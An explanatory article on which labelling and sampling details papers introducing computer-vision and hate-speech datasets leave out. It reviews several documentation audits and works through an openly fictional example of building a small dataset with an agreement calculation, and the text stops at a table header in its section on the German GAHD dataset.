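# Unreported labelling and sampling choices in computer-vision and hate-speech datasets

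## What is a reference dataset, and what choices go into making one?

A reference dataset, or benchmark, is a shared collection of labelled items that many researchers use to train or compare computer models. In computer vision, the items are photographs or video, and the labels name what is in them. In hate-speech detection, the items are mostly online posts and comments, and the labels mark which ones attack people for belonging to a group. The magazine Logic has described benchmarks as "measurement devices" that estimate how well AI software will do in the real world. The magazine's main example is ImageNet, which holds millions of pictures from the web.

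Someone decides which photographs or comments go into such a collection and which label each one gets. Assigning the labels is called labelling, or annotation. The annotator may be an author of the dataset, a student, an expert, a company employee or a crowdworker, who earns a small sum per task on an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Later users learn about these decisions mainly from the paper that introduces the dataset, and many such papers leave out a good part of them. Several research groups have counted which details these papers report and which they omit. Such a count is called a documentation audit, and its figures are hard to interpret without some idea of what there was to report.

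### Tasks, training and scoring

In this field, a task is a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as from a photograph to the word "bicycle". Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, adopt the computational linguist David Schlangen's point that a task can be defined in words ("decide whether the writer of this comment attacks people for their religion") or by listing the pairs of inputs and outputs in the dataset. Models learn from the pairs, so if the annotators applied a different rule from the one in the authors' written definition, the models learn the annotators' rule.

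Dataset makers usually divide a dataset into a training set and a test set. During training, a program adjusts the model until its outputs come close to the labels in the training set. Researchers then run the model on the test set, which played no part in training, and count how often its output matches the label. A model that matches 170 labels out of 200 has an accuracy of 85%.

The test labels serve as the ground truth, which means only that the dataset's makers treat them as correct. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, collect estimates of how many such labels are wrong. The estimates range from about 6% in the test set of CoNLL-2003, which marks names in news text, to as much as 30% in GoEmotions, a set of online comments labelled for emotion. A model that gives a better answer than the annotators did on a mislabelled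 item is marked wrong.

### A small dataset from start to finish

Suppose that four researchers want to train a model to find hateful comments on a city's online forum. (Both the group and its numbers are fictional.)

They first choose two categories, "hateful" and "not hateful". They could have added a third for comments that are rude but attack no group, or let annotators answer "unsure", and either would have changed the labels. Readers therefore need to know how each category was defined and every answer annotators could give. Convenience can also influence the choice of categories. *The agency of computer vision models as optical instruments*, a study of six widely cited vision datasets, traces their categories largely to the uses the makers had in mind and the images they could download. It also finds that the makers preferred things that words can identify unambiguously.

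The researchers next select candidate items. The forum holds far more comments than the group can label, so they search three months of it, January to March, for 25 words that they expect to find in hateful comments, which gives them 6,200 comments. They delete duplicates, comments of fewer than five words and anything that a language detector does not classify as English. This leaves 4,100 comments, from which they draw 1,000 at random. All these are sampling choices, meaning decisions on sources, search terms, dates, filters and thresholds that determine which items enter a dataset. Searching by word makes sense because, as Klie and colleagues point out, labelling is ineffective when the thing of interest rarely appears in the texts. But Klie and colleagues also want the texts to represent those the model will be used on, and this search excludes every hateful comment that contains none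 of the 25 words. To judge what the dataset represents, a reader needs the name of the forum, the dates, the word list, each filter with its threshold, and the number of comments that each filter removed.

The group then hires nine students from its own university, pays them by the hour and holds one training session. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, an audit of papers in natural language processing (the computer handling of text), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) ask authors to report how many annotators they recruited and how, along with the annotators' training, expertise, command of the language and pay. For subjective matters such as hate speech, they also ask for age, gender, country of residence, country of origin and political orientation, but say that nobody should collect sensitive personal data without need. Where a language model does the labelling, they ask for the exact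 model and version, the prompts, and how the researchers checked its output.

The students also receive a one-sentence instruction to mark a comment as hateful if its writer attacks people because of their religion, origin or skin colour. Klie and colleagues observe that instructions for complicated projects often fill many pages, while those for crowdworkers often fit on the labelling screen. A reader needs the exact text, because a paraphrase in the paper is likely to drop the borderline cases, where annotators tend to differ. If the researchers revise the text halfway through, a reader also needs to know whether the students rechecked the comments they had already labelled.

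### Measuring agreement

Before the main round, the group runs a pilot study, a small trial of the procedure. Two of the students, A and B, label the same 100 comments without consulting each other.

| | B: hateful | B: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: hateful** | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| **A: not hateful** | 3 | 67 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 27 + 67 = 94 comments. Some of that agreement would have come about by luck, and how much depends on how common each label is. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the case of a collection in which 95% of the items belong to one category. Two people who labelled at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. Cohen's kappa is a measure of inter-annotator agreement that corrects for this:

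κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A and B each chose "hateful" for 30% of the comments and "not hateful" for 70%. By chance, both would choose "hateful" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the comments and "not hateful" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so Aₑ is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.36 / 0.42, or about 0.86, which means the students reached about 86% of the agreement possible beyond chance. When there are more than two annotators or some labels are missing, researchers often use a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha.

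By the field's usual standards, 0.86 is a good result. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta say that computational linguists widely take a value of 0.8 as a guarantee that data is usable. They dispute that it guarantees this, and Klie and colleagues call the usual cut-offs arbitrary.

Now suppose that both students misread their one-sentence instruction in the same way. The instruction concerns what the writer of a comment does, but A and B apply it to any comment that contains an attack, even when the writer quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. In 12 of the 27 comments that both marked as hateful, the writer is condemning a quoted remark. Those 12 labels are wrong by the group's own definition, but each counts as an agreement, so kappa stays at 0.86. If only A had misread the instruction, the two would have agreed on only 82 comments and kappa would have dropped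 to about 0.52, even though the labels as a whole would have been more accurate.

Artstein and Poesio compare the situation to two observers of the same event who share a prejudice and are both wrong. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020), an audit of papers that classify tweets, points out that when definitions are vague or missing, annotators can all misunderstand the task in the same way, and agreement figures won't reveal it. A model trained on the students' labels will learn their misreading, and its score won't suffer because the test set contains the same mistake. Reidsma and Carletta showed that models can cope with random disagreement between annotators, but when the disagreement follows a pattern, models learn the pattern and their scores are inflated. If the group publishes its kappa without the instruction, nobody outside can check the labels against the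 rule the students were given.

### From several labels to one

Suppose the group misses the mistake and goes ahead. In the main round, three students label each of the 1,000 comments. All three choose "hateful" for 220 comments, two of the three for another 90, one of the three for 120, and none for the remaining 570. Adjudication turns conflicting labels into a single final one. A majority vote makes 310 comments hateful, requiring a unanimous vote makes it 220, and counting a single vote as enough makes it 430. The adjudication rule can be written in one line, but it determines whether the same labels produce a dataset that is 22%, 31% or 43% hateful.

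Instead of taking a majority vote, dataset makers can have an expert go through the disputed comments, ask the annotators to talk them over, or use a statistical procedure that gives more weight to annotators who seem more reliable. Klie and colleagues pass on a warning that majority votes may drown out valid minority views, and they advise researchers to publish each annotator's labels, which would let later users combine them under another rule. The warning matters most where no single answer is right. Paullada and colleagues report that several researchers see labelling as interpretive work, and fault the field for treating the final label as a fact about the item.

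The four researchers take the majority vote. Last, they split the comments at random into 800 for training and 200 for testing. A forum regular who wrote dozens of the comments will then appear in both sets, and a model can score higher by recognising that person's phrasing. Splitting by writer would prevent this. Because 31% of the comments are hateful, a program that labels every comment "not hateful" is right on roughly 69% of the test set, so an accuracy of 85% is less impressive than it seems. A reader needs to know the splitting rule and the share of each label in both sets.

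### What a missing detail can mean

Authors can record these details in the body of the paper, but publications have length limits, so some may end up in an appendix or a supplementary file. Others are on the project's website, in the files that come with the data, or on a dataset card, a short structured description that accompanies the download. Auditors differ in which of these sources they check. Klie and colleagues worked from the published papers. Geiger and colleagues also accepted labelling instructions in supplementary material, but they did not follow links to the data. For *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), an audit of computer-vision datasets, Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna also consulted websites, slide decks and the datasets themselves.

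If the paper on the forum dataset doesn't mention the students' pay, an auditor cannot tell whether the students were unpaid, whether the researchers paid them but didn't record it, or whether the hourly rate is on the project's website, where the auditor did not look. The auditor records all three cases as "not reported". Real audits have the same ambiguity. Klie and colleagues could not establish the adjudication method for 92 papers, 46% of those to which the question applied. Some of these groups may have had no fixed procedure, while others may have used a majority vote and thought it too obvious to mention.

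Authors rarely say that they skipped a step, so a missing detail may mean that they did. Among 74 papers with newly made labels, Geiger and colleagues found 34 that did not report whether several annotators had labelled the same items, and only three that reported that they had not. They thought it quite likely that the groups behind the 34 papers had not used overlapping labels either. Kunilovskaya and colleagues decline to draw such inferences and treat a missing detail only as a gap in transparency. Geiger and colleagues' guess is reasonable for this step, because authors have good reason to mention overlap, which makes a dataset look more reliable. A similar guess would be much weaker for pay or a list of search terms, which authors may not think worth mentioning.

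Some details don't apply to every dataset. A dataset with a single annotator has no agreement figure, for example, and one made without crowdworkers has no crowdworker screening to describe. Kunilovskaya and colleagues exclude such details when they score a paper. Counting them as omissions would produce a worse figure for the same papers.

A paper can also report a practice that the researchers did not follow. In medicine, for example, Wu, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Randomized trials published in some Chinese journals*, interviewed authors by telephone about 2,235 papers on clinical trials described as randomised, meaning that chance decided which patients received which treatment. Only 207 of the trials had used an accepted method of randomisation. In 1,913 cases the authors had not fully understood what randomisation requires, and someone auditing only the papers could have wrongly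 concluded that these trials were randomised.

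## What do computer-vision dataset papers leave out?

Papers that introduce computer-vision datasets tend to describe the images, and often the cameras, more fully than the people who labelled the images. Most of the evidence comes from *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, in which Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna examined what 114 of these papers reported. More than a third of the papers that relied on human annotators did not describe them, and only a handful mentioned pay. But about half of the datasets in the study date from 2011 or earlier, and later audits cover narrower areas or use weaker methods.

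### How the 2021 audit chose and read its papers

To find datasets that people in the field were using, the three researchers started from research papers. They gathered records of 50,694 papers from the proceedings of the IEEE, an engineering association that publishes the papers from most of the leading computer-vision conferences. They used the papers' keywords to list tasks, such as gender classification and body detection. For each task, they picked five papers at random and noted every dataset that the papers used or cited. They then followed references from these datasets to others, and added 66 face datasets from a list that Scheuerman and other colleagues had published earlier. They counted 487 datasets in total.

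The full collection was too large to read closely, so the researchers sampled 113 datasets. They took all 13 with more than 4,000 citations on Google Scholar, to cover the most popular ones, and drew another 100 in proportion to the make-up of the whole collection. The sample has 47 datasets of faces, 25 of bodies and 41 of other things, such as objects and scenes. ImageNet has two major papers, which the researchers read separately, so their counts are out of 114 publications.

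Scheuerman and two co-authors recorded 95 variables for each publication, from the motive for making the dataset to whether anyone could still download it. They added variables as they read. For instance, after finding images of computer-generated people, they began recording whether a dataset's human subjects were real. Scheuerman did most of the coding. Each author then checked five randomly chosen datasets from the others' share, the three discussed their disagreements, and they ran a program to look for contradictory entries. They chose not to calculate an agreement figure because the coding required an understanding of how vision datasets are made and individual entries would be open to dispute. They also collected sentences in which dataset makers praised or justified their work, and used these to support their argument that the field puts efficiency before care.

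### The people who labelled the images

Of the 114 publications, 63 used human annotators. Of these 63, 40 describe the annotators, five give demographic details such as age and gender, and four state whether the annotators were paid. Among the publications that name a type of annotator, 23 used outside workers, mostly from Mechanical Turk, nine used the authors themselves, six used students and five used a mixture.

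People on Mechanical Turk work for money, so at least a dozen of these groups, and probably more, must have paid their annotators, but their papers don't state how much. Dataset makers were more willing to mention the time or money that labelling takes. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* lists eleven datasets whose makers did so. The makers of the Stanford Region Labeling dataset, one of the eleven, reported spending less than $250 in total on Mechanical Turk. Readers can't work out an hourly wage from that total without knowing how long the work took.

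Five publications reported demographic details about their annotators, including the paper on the Child Affective Facial Expression set, a collection of photographs of children showing emotions. Its annotators were 100 undergraduates at the Newark campus of Rutgers University, half men and half women, with an average age of 21.2. The paper also reports their race and ethnicity. Later users can therefore ask whether American students in their early twenties read a child's face as parents, teachers or people in another country would. The other 58 publications with human annotators gave no demographic details about them.

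Dataset makers disclosed more about the people in the pictures. They gave some information about those people's social and demographic make-up for 41 of the 100 datasets that show people. They mentioned an ethics board review for only five of the 100.

If a paper leaves details such as labelling instructions to the project's website, those details can disappear with the site, leaving the paper as the only record. Of the 69 publications that gave a web address for the dataset, 46 had an address that still worked when the researchers tried it. The researchers could still download 59 of the 80 datasets that had been open to anyone without registration. Most of the groups kept their data on a personal or laboratory page, and only one had placed it in an institutional repository, where a library or archive looks after it.

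### Space, equipment and claims about sampling

The researchers calculated the share of each paper's paragraphs that were about the dataset. The average was 41%, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points, but few papers were close to the average. Authors tended to devote either almost the whole paper to the dataset or very little of it, so the distribution has one peak near 0% and another near 100%. Of the 114 publications, 97 also presented a new algorithm, and in 53 a method or algorithm was the main contribution.

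Some papers that give little space to the dataset still describe the equipment in detail. The paper on CMU Multi-PIE, a face dataset, describes 15 cameras and 18 flashes connected to a set of Linux computers, with one more computer to control the rest. The paper on KAIST, a driving dataset, discusses the focal length of the lens and compares the set-up with one by the car maker Tesla. When researchers take the photographs themselves, the equipment is one of their sampling choices, because it fixes the lighting and angle of everything in the dataset. Another group would need these details to repeat the work, and would need the labelling instructions for the same reason.

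Researchers who collect existing photographs have no cameras to describe, and some instead offer a general assurance about the images. PASCAL VOC, a series of object-recognition datasets that was long a standard test in the field, used personal photographs that vision researchers had neither taken nor selected. It called the result "a very 'unbiased' dataset", meaning only that nobody had taken the pictures with object recognition in mind. But people take personal photographs for their own purposes and choose which ones to share. VAIS, a dataset of ships, avoided web images because more attractive pictures are more likely to end up online. INRIA Pedestrian argued that many of its subjects were bystanders in the background, so their poses had no particular bias.

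The three researchers found that dataset makers often left claims of this kind unexplained and rarely discussed where in the world their images came from. Some of the claims may well be true, and a dataset maker could support one by counting, for example, how many photographs come from each country or how often each pose occurs. Labeled Faces in the Wild is more careful and states that no single distribution of faces is the natural one for every use. All of this evidence on sampling consists of examples, and the audit reports no count of the publications that omitted their search terms, dates or filters.

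### How far the counts can be trusted

The papers in the sample were published between 1994 and 2020, and the mean and median publication year are both 2011. The best-known templates for documenting datasets appeared only in 2018, so the counts mostly reflect what authors reported before those templates existed, and they are poor evidence about a dataset paper from 2026.

The lack of an agreement figure matters more for some variables than for others. Two readers would probably agree on whether a paper mentions pay, but they could easily differ on whether a passing reference to "workers" counts as a description of the annotators. This kind of ambiguity may have affected the audit's own counts. The four types of annotator add up to 43 (23 + 9 + 6 + 5), although the researchers say that only 40 publications described their annotators. If 43 is right, the share of publications without a description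 falls only from 37% to 32%.

The account of how the researchers built the collection contains a larger mismatch. The stages of the search add up to 752 datasets, but the stated total is 487. A note mentions that the researchers found more datasets while coding, for a total of 753, so the search figures may include these later finds. The sample also differs in makeup from the collection. The 13 most cited datasets make up about 12% of the sample but less than 3% of the 487, and face datasets make up four in ten of the sample. The researchers published their codebook and all their coded data, so anyone can recalculate the results with different weights.

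### Race and gender labels in face datasets

Many face datasets carry labels for race and gender, which an annotator cannot simply read off a photograph. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) examined 92 image databases that appeared in research papers on facial analysis between 2014 and 2019. (This project supplied the 66 extra face datasets for the later audit, so the two studies are not independent.) In 33 of the databases, every image had a gender label, and in 15 of those, every image also had a race label. The makers explained how they had assigned the gender labels in only four of the 33 cases, and the race labels in six of the 15. They gave a source for their definition of the categories in only two cases for gender and three for race.

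Scheuerman and colleagues required little of an explanation, accepting, for instance, a statement that the makers had asked twelve crowdworkers about each face. Another 25 databases had no labels on individual images but came with summary figures, such as the percentage of women. For 24 of these, the makers did not say where the categories came from, so the researchers had to assume that the makers had either asked the people in the photographs or judged by looking. The makers of MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs, did not give detailed summary figures. They wrote that the dataset's large scale guaranteed its diversity, but a larger sample from a skewed source is still skewed.

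The makers who did explain themselves had used very different procedures:

| Database | What the labels record | How the makers assigned them |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot Parliaments Benchmark | Skin type on a medical scale, in place of race; male or female | Three annotators, including the authors, labelled each face; a dermatologist gave the final skin type; gender came from names, titles and photographs |
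| IBM Diversity in Faces | Skin colour and facial proportions; gender as a score from 0 to 1, and as male or female | A program estimated the gender score; crowdworkers also judged gender by eye |
| MORPH | Race, with "other" as one option | The photographs came from public records; where one person's images carried different races, the team took the commonest label, agreed on one by looking, or chose "other" |
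| 10k US Adult Faces | Seven categories, including "Hispanic", "Middle Eastern" and "other" | Twelve Mechanical Turk workers judged each face |
| PubFig | "Male" and "attractive woman", among other labels | Three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each image; the makers kept only unanimous labels |

A race label can thus stand for an official record, a doctor's reading of skin type or the impression of twelve strangers. These will often agree, but they are different measurements, so a model's accuracy means something different for each. If a model's prediction differs from a label in 10k US Adult Faces, it differs from crowdworkers' impressions, and the person in the photograph might agree with the prediction. Users of the nine databases that don't explain their race labels cannot tell which kind of measurement they have. Readers also need to see the full list of categories, since PubFig's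 two gender labels include no plain "woman" and no "attractive man".

### More recent audits

The most thorough recent count of unreported details in any part of computer vision concerns medical imaging. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) covers 249 competitions from 2018 to 2023. Competition organisers release labelled images, set one or more tasks, such as outlining a tumour, and rank the algorithms that other teams submit. Researchers often use the data as a benchmark for years afterwards. Thirty observers coded the 458 tasks under a double-blind procedure, using competition websites, papers and registered design documents, and graded many details as fully described, partly described or missing.

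The organisers fully documented the labelling protocol in 40% of the tasks and partly documented it in some of the others. For 42% of the tasks, the observers found no description of the software that annotators had used, and for 27% they could not establish how expert the annotators were. In 74%, the organisers did not report how much the annotators differed from one another, or from themselves on a second attempt. Some of these tasks had only one annotator per case, but the median was two. This gap is serious in medicine because two radiologists may outline the same tumour differently, and unless readers know by how much, they can't judge whether a model's error is larger than the normal difference between doctors.

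Reinke and colleagues also found that the organisers gave no criteria for selecting cases in 49% of the tasks, and adequately described how they had split the data, for example into training and test sets, in only 19%. A reader therefore cannot tell whether a model that does well on such a task was given only clear-cut cases or a typical mix from one hospital. Unlike the older vision papers, the organisers often left out equipment too, with no information on the scanner or other device for 43% of the tasks. The datasets are much newer than those in the 2021 audit, so time alone has evidently not solved the problem. But medical competitions are a special case, and their figures do not carry over to datasets of street scenes or household objects.

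There seems to be no recent audit of vision datasets in general on the scale of Kunilovskaya and colleagues' audit of language research. The nearest equivalent is a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, *Behind the Labels* (Scorția, 2025). It started from the most cited papers at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, over the previous two, five and fifteen years. It checked the 20 most influential datasets for each period, 45 different ones in all, for 27 details about their labelling. Of the details that applied, 29.6% were missing. The figure was 46% for PASCAL VOC 2007, 36% for ImageNet and 19% for COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes. The total number of annotators was missing for 67% of the datasets, and information about annotator screening was missing for 52%. Only ten of the 45 datasets had a named measure of agreement between annotators, and none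 used Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha.

These results call for caution because Scorția did not test whether different coders would have reached the same judgements. Scorția also gives the number of datasets as 60 in one place and 45 in another, apparently because a dataset that was popular in several periods counts more than once. Information on pay was missing for 41% of Scorția's datasets, much lower than in the 2021 audit, where it was missing for 59 of the 63 publications with human annotators (94%). The difference may arise because famous datasets have better papers, or because Scorția's coders took any mention of Mechanical Turk as a report of payment, which Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna evidently did not do.

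In the thesis, the share of missing details falls from 33.7% in the fifteen-year period to 29.3% in the five-year period and 26.2% in the most recent two years. These periods overlap and refer to when other researchers used a dataset, so COCO, whose paper dates from 2014, counts in all three. The decline at least partly reflects researchers moving from the poorly documented PASCAL VOC to the better documented COCO. It does not establish that newer dataset papers report more than older ones.

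In *TEDI*, Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) audited the documentation of 114 datasets that contain human voices, including many video datasets. They could not identify the source of the labels or other annotations in 12% of them. The documentation of just over half of the crowdsourced datasets included some mention of whether participants were paid. That share is far higher than in the 2021 audit, but it is based on only about a dozen datasets whose main recordings were crowdsourced, and it is at best indirect evidence about the pay of people who label images.

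### Labelling instructions

None of these audits shows how often a reader can obtain the exact text that annotators saw. There is no formal count for vision datasets, but Chang, Ferroni and colleagues (2023), in *Thinking Like an Annotator*, tried to get the labelling instructions for COCO, ADE20K and OpenImages, three large datasets for recognising objects and scenes, and failed each time. COCO's makers hired crowdworkers, so they must have given them some instructions. Chang and colleagues conclude that the makers of most influential datasets have not released their instructions. They add that even *Datasheets for Datasets*, the best-known proposal for documenting datasets, does not include a request for them.

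Instructions for labelling images usually combine text with pictures. For the category "motorbike", annotators might see a definition, a photograph of an ordinary two-wheeled motorbike and one of a rare three-wheeled type. Dataset makers seldom get the instructions right at the first attempt. Annotators come across objects they don't know how to label, the makers decide how to label them and add the case to the instructions, and the cycle repeats. The final instructions can cost as much to produce as the labels. Papers report very little of this process. For the 2026 review *Data Annotation as Measurement*, researchers looked for papers on how annotation teams put recommended practices to use, and struggled to find any. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), an interview study with people who build such systems, one practitioner likewise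 complained that datasets sometimes lack information about how the annotations were made.

An unpublished rule can make correct labels look like errors. Chang and colleagues mention a dataset whose makers told annotators not to label vehicles outside the drivable parts of the scene. Someone who doesn't know the rule will think the annotators overlooked a parked car, and a model that detects the car will lose points for it. Later experiments have tested how changes in instructions affect image labels.

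Chang and colleagues could not get the original labelling instructions, so they tried to work out instructions from the finished labels, a task they call Labeling Instruction Generation. Their program uses an existing model that turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a phrase that fits it get similar lists. For each category, the program tries pairs of an example picture and a short phrase as search queries, and keeps the set of pairs that best retrieves the images with that label. These pairs form a small illustrated guide to the category.

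The researchers tested these guides on NuImages, a collection of street scenes, because its labelling instructions are public. They showed people the original and generated instructions side by side and asked which they would prefer for future labelling. People chose the generated version 44% of the time, so it was nearly as popular as the original. The researchers also measured how well each set of instructions worked as a search query on images that the program had not seen before. The generated set scored 12.9 points higher than the original on a scale of 0 to 100.

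That second result also shows the limits of the method. Annotators received the original instructions, so a generated set that outscores them is a better search query but not a more faithful copy. The most direct test would be to have new annotators label a full dataset using the generated instructions and then check the quality of their labels, but the researchers considered this too expensive. They also acknowledge that the generated text can be less detailed than a human description, and that the guides contain no negative examples, meaning pictures of things that annotators should leave out. Some rules, such as the one about vehicles outside the drivable area, consist only of such exclusions. Because the program works from the labels, it can only recover what annotators did, including any shared misreading of their instructions.

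## What do hate-speech dataset papers leave out?

Papers that introduce hate-speech datasets usually define the abuse they cover and name the platform the posts came from. They give much less information about the annotators. In a survey of 135 datasets, more than half came without details of the annotators' backgrounds, and very few papers discussed pay. The earliest relevant audit covers papers that classify tweets, with hate speech as one subject among many.

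### Papers that classify tweets

In *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, Geiger and colleagues examined 164 papers from 2010 to 2018 whose titles or abstracts mention Twitter together with machine learning or classification. They took 135 from the preprint server arXiv and 29 from Scopus, a database of peer-reviewed work. Besides hate speech, the papers dealt with public opinion, health and computer security, so the results describe tweet classification as a whole. The questions about labelling apply only to the 74 papers whose authors obtained new labels from people.

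The auditors treated their own review as a labelling project. Each week, five students independently read the same papers, answered up to 13 questions about each one, and then met with the team leader to settle their differences. In this first round, all the readers gave the same answer only 67% of the time on average. The team then tightened its rules, and at least two people rechecked every paper. Full agreement rose to about 84%, partly because fewer readers had to agree.

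Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, repeated the audit with 200 papers from the life, physical and social sciences. Of these, 141 presented a new model that sorts items into categories, and the auditors concluded that 103 of the 141 relied on human labels. They had to infer this for 39 of the 103, which contained no statement that humans had made the labels. A typical case is a medical paper that uses diagnoses from patient records without mentioning that a doctor made them. Of the 103 papers, 58 only reused existing labels, and the other 45 had new ones.

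| Detail | Tweet papers with no information | Papers across disciplines with no information |
|---|---|---|
| Who the annotators were | 18 of 74 (24%) | 19 of 45 (42%) |
| How many there were | 33 of 74 (45%) | 29 of 45 (64%) |
| What instructions they received | 35 of 74 (47%) | 22 of 45 (49%) |
| What training they had | 63 of 74 (85%) | 38 of 45 (84%) |
| What compensation they received | 11 of 11 with crowdworkers | 31 of 45 (69%) |
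| Where to find the labelled data | 66 of 74 (89%) | 40 of 45 (89%) |

The two compensation results measure different things. The 2020 team asked only about crowdworkers, and noticed that some papers with other annotators, such as students, discussed pay. The 2021 team asked about every kind of annotator and counted authorship of the paper as compensation, which was the answer for ten of the 14 papers that gave one. In the other four, the annotators were volunteers or received nothing, and none of the 45 papers reported a payment in money.

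The figures for instructions may make the tweet papers' reporting look better than it was. Geiger and colleagues gave the benefit of the doubt to papers whose authors had labelled the tweets themselves and printed a definition, but only implied that they had labelled by it. Training has the worst figures of the details about annotators, but Geiger and colleagues were not very concerned about it. They counted only sessions in which annotators received feedback or could ask questions, and they thought that many tasks need no such session. The case for skipping these sessions is weaker for labelling hate speech than for, say, deciding whether a tweet is in English.

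Both teams also gave each paper with new labels a score from 0 to 1 for the share of applicable details it reported. The averages were 0.44 and 0.47, but scores clustered at roughly 0.25 to 0.3 and again at about 0.7, which suggests two groups of researchers with different habits. In the 2021 audit, journal articles scored higher than conference papers (0.53 against 0.31 on average), possibly because conference papers are shorter and go through only one cycle of peer review.

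Before discussion, the 2021 readers agreed even less than the 2020 team, with full agreement on only 48% of answers. Geiger, Cope and colleagues attribute most of the differences to someone overlooking a passage. At least four people read every paper and are unlikely to have all missed the same passage, so the counts of missing details are more reliable than the 48% suggests.

### Three audits of hate-speech datasets

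More recent audits deal with hate-speech datasets themselves. The largest, *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024), covers 492 datasets from 341 papers published up to March 2022. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) covers 135 datasets in 36 languages, including some from 2023 and later. For *HATEPRISM*, Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues (2025) answered 34 questions about each of 38 papers from 2017 to 2023, as part of a comparison with national laws and platform rules. All three groups interpret hate speech broadly, so they include datasets of offensive language and cyberbullying.

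The samples overlap because Wang and colleagues started from a public catalogue of hate-speech datasets, and Yu and colleagues included everything in that catalogue at the time. Agreement between these two audits is therefore only weak confirmation of their findings. Rizwan and colleagues favoured frequently cited papers and leading conferences, except in languages with few datasets, where they took most or all of what existed.

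Definitions are fairly common. Wang and colleagues found one for 112 (83%) of the 135 datasets they reviewed, and 71 of these were adopted from earlier work. Rizwan and colleagues found a clear definition of hate speech in only 66% of the papers they reviewed, or about 25 of 38. One likely reason for the lower figure is that some of these papers concern cyberbullying or offensive language and may contain a definition of that instead. Wang and colleagues also counted datasets rather than papers, so a paper with one definition and three datasets can count three times. Rizwan and colleagues' sample is also small enough that judging five papers differently would change their figure by 13 percentage points.

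A paper's definition of hate speech may also differ from the law. Only six of the 38 papers in *HATEPRISM* compared their definition with national regulations, and only three referred to a platform's rules.

Wang and colleagues argue that every definition of hate speech is what the sociologist Max Weber called an "ideal type", a deliberately simplified picture that emphasizes some features of a phenomenon and neglects others. Of the definitions they surveyed, 60% name the characteristics that make someone a target, such as religion, and 36% mention the writer's intent. Two careful teams could therefore label the same insult differently, so Wang and colleagues ask researchers to write down the assumptions behind their chosen definition rather than settle on a single one for the whole field.

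Information about the annotators is much scarcer. The documentation for 78 of the 135 datasets includes no demographic details, although people from different backgrounds can label the same post differently. For the other 57, it includes at least one characteristic but may include little else. It includes age for 33 datasets, gender for 33 and language for 32, but sexual orientation for only six and political leaning for three.

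The same survey partly describes how the annotators worked. In 13 datasets, a single person labelled each item at some stage. Where only some of the annotators labelled each item, the whole group had between three and 50 people. The makers of 69 datasets reported no quality checks or described them unclearly. The rest used checks such as meetings about difficult posts (24 datasets), training at the start (13) and test questions (12). The makers of nine datasets discarded posts on which annotators disagreed. Later users need to know this because the remaining posts are easier to classify than what people actually post.

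Only eight papers in the survey discussed how the researchers had recruited annotators or other participants, and these discussions were mostly about pay. Wang and colleagues counted them under research ethics, so they may have missed hourly rates given elsewhere in a paper. They found 14 papers that mentioned approval or an exemption from an ethics board. Yu and colleagues recorded the number of annotators, their instructions and incentives, and the period the posts cover. Their article gives no totals for these details, but their full table is online, so anyone could work them out.

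### Sources, sampling and target groups

Dataset makers are most open about their sources. Yu and colleagues could tell for all 341 papers whether the posts came from one platform or several, and 252 papers used just one. In all three audits, Twitter was the source in more than half of cases. The datasets themselves can be harder to find. About half of the 492 datasets were supposed to be available through a link or on request, but for 21 of them the link was wrong or no longer worked.

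The audits seem to conflict on how dataset makers chose posts from these platforms. Yu and colleagues found an explicit collection procedure for only 170 of their 492 datasets (35%), and 52 of the 170 relied on word lists or similar resources. Wang and colleagues' sample was less than a third the size, yet it included 73 datasets whose makers had searched by keyword. The two groups probably applied different criteria, since their samples overlap heavily, though newer datasets could account for part of the difference. Wang and colleagues counted any search for particular words or hashtags, and a dataset could appear under several methods. Yu and colleagues seem to have required a more deliberate strategy, such as a specially compiled word list.

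If so, 35% is too low an estimate of how often papers describe their sampling at all. But a paper can meet that looser standard by mentioning a keyword search without listing the keywords, and readers then can't tell which kinds of hateful post the search would have missed.

A user also needs to know whom the posts attack. Yu and colleagues found that the makers of 314 of the 492 datasets (64%) had named at least one target group in their definition, sampling or labels. The other 178 are not necessarily badly documented, since some makers set out to study abuse in general.

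The researchers then took a closer look at 15 widely cited English datasets. They compared the groups in each definition with those that the makers had specifically sampled, labelled or analysed:

- For three datasets, the two lists were the same.
- For seven, the makers defined hate speech by naming groups but did not label which group a post attacked. Often the annotators recorded only whether a post was hateful.
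- For two, the makers labelled groups that were missing from their definition. One team set out to study hatred of immigrants and added politicians after coming across discussions of them in the data.
- For three, the makers named no groups at either stage.

Yu and colleagues also searched the hateful posts in these datasets for words associated with particular groups. Even when a dataset's makers had named the targets of hate it covered, a category they had not named could account for up to 16% of the hateful posts. This estimate is rough, because the researchers found the right target in only 21 of the 33 matches they checked by hand, and their word list for age includes "hitler" and "karen".

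### A well-documented dataset

The German dataset GAHD is an example of much fuller reporting. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, describe how they assembled 10,996 texts, most of which they expected to fool a program that detects hate speech. They collected the texts in four rounds and report the source and size of each:

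| Round | Source | Texts | Hateful |
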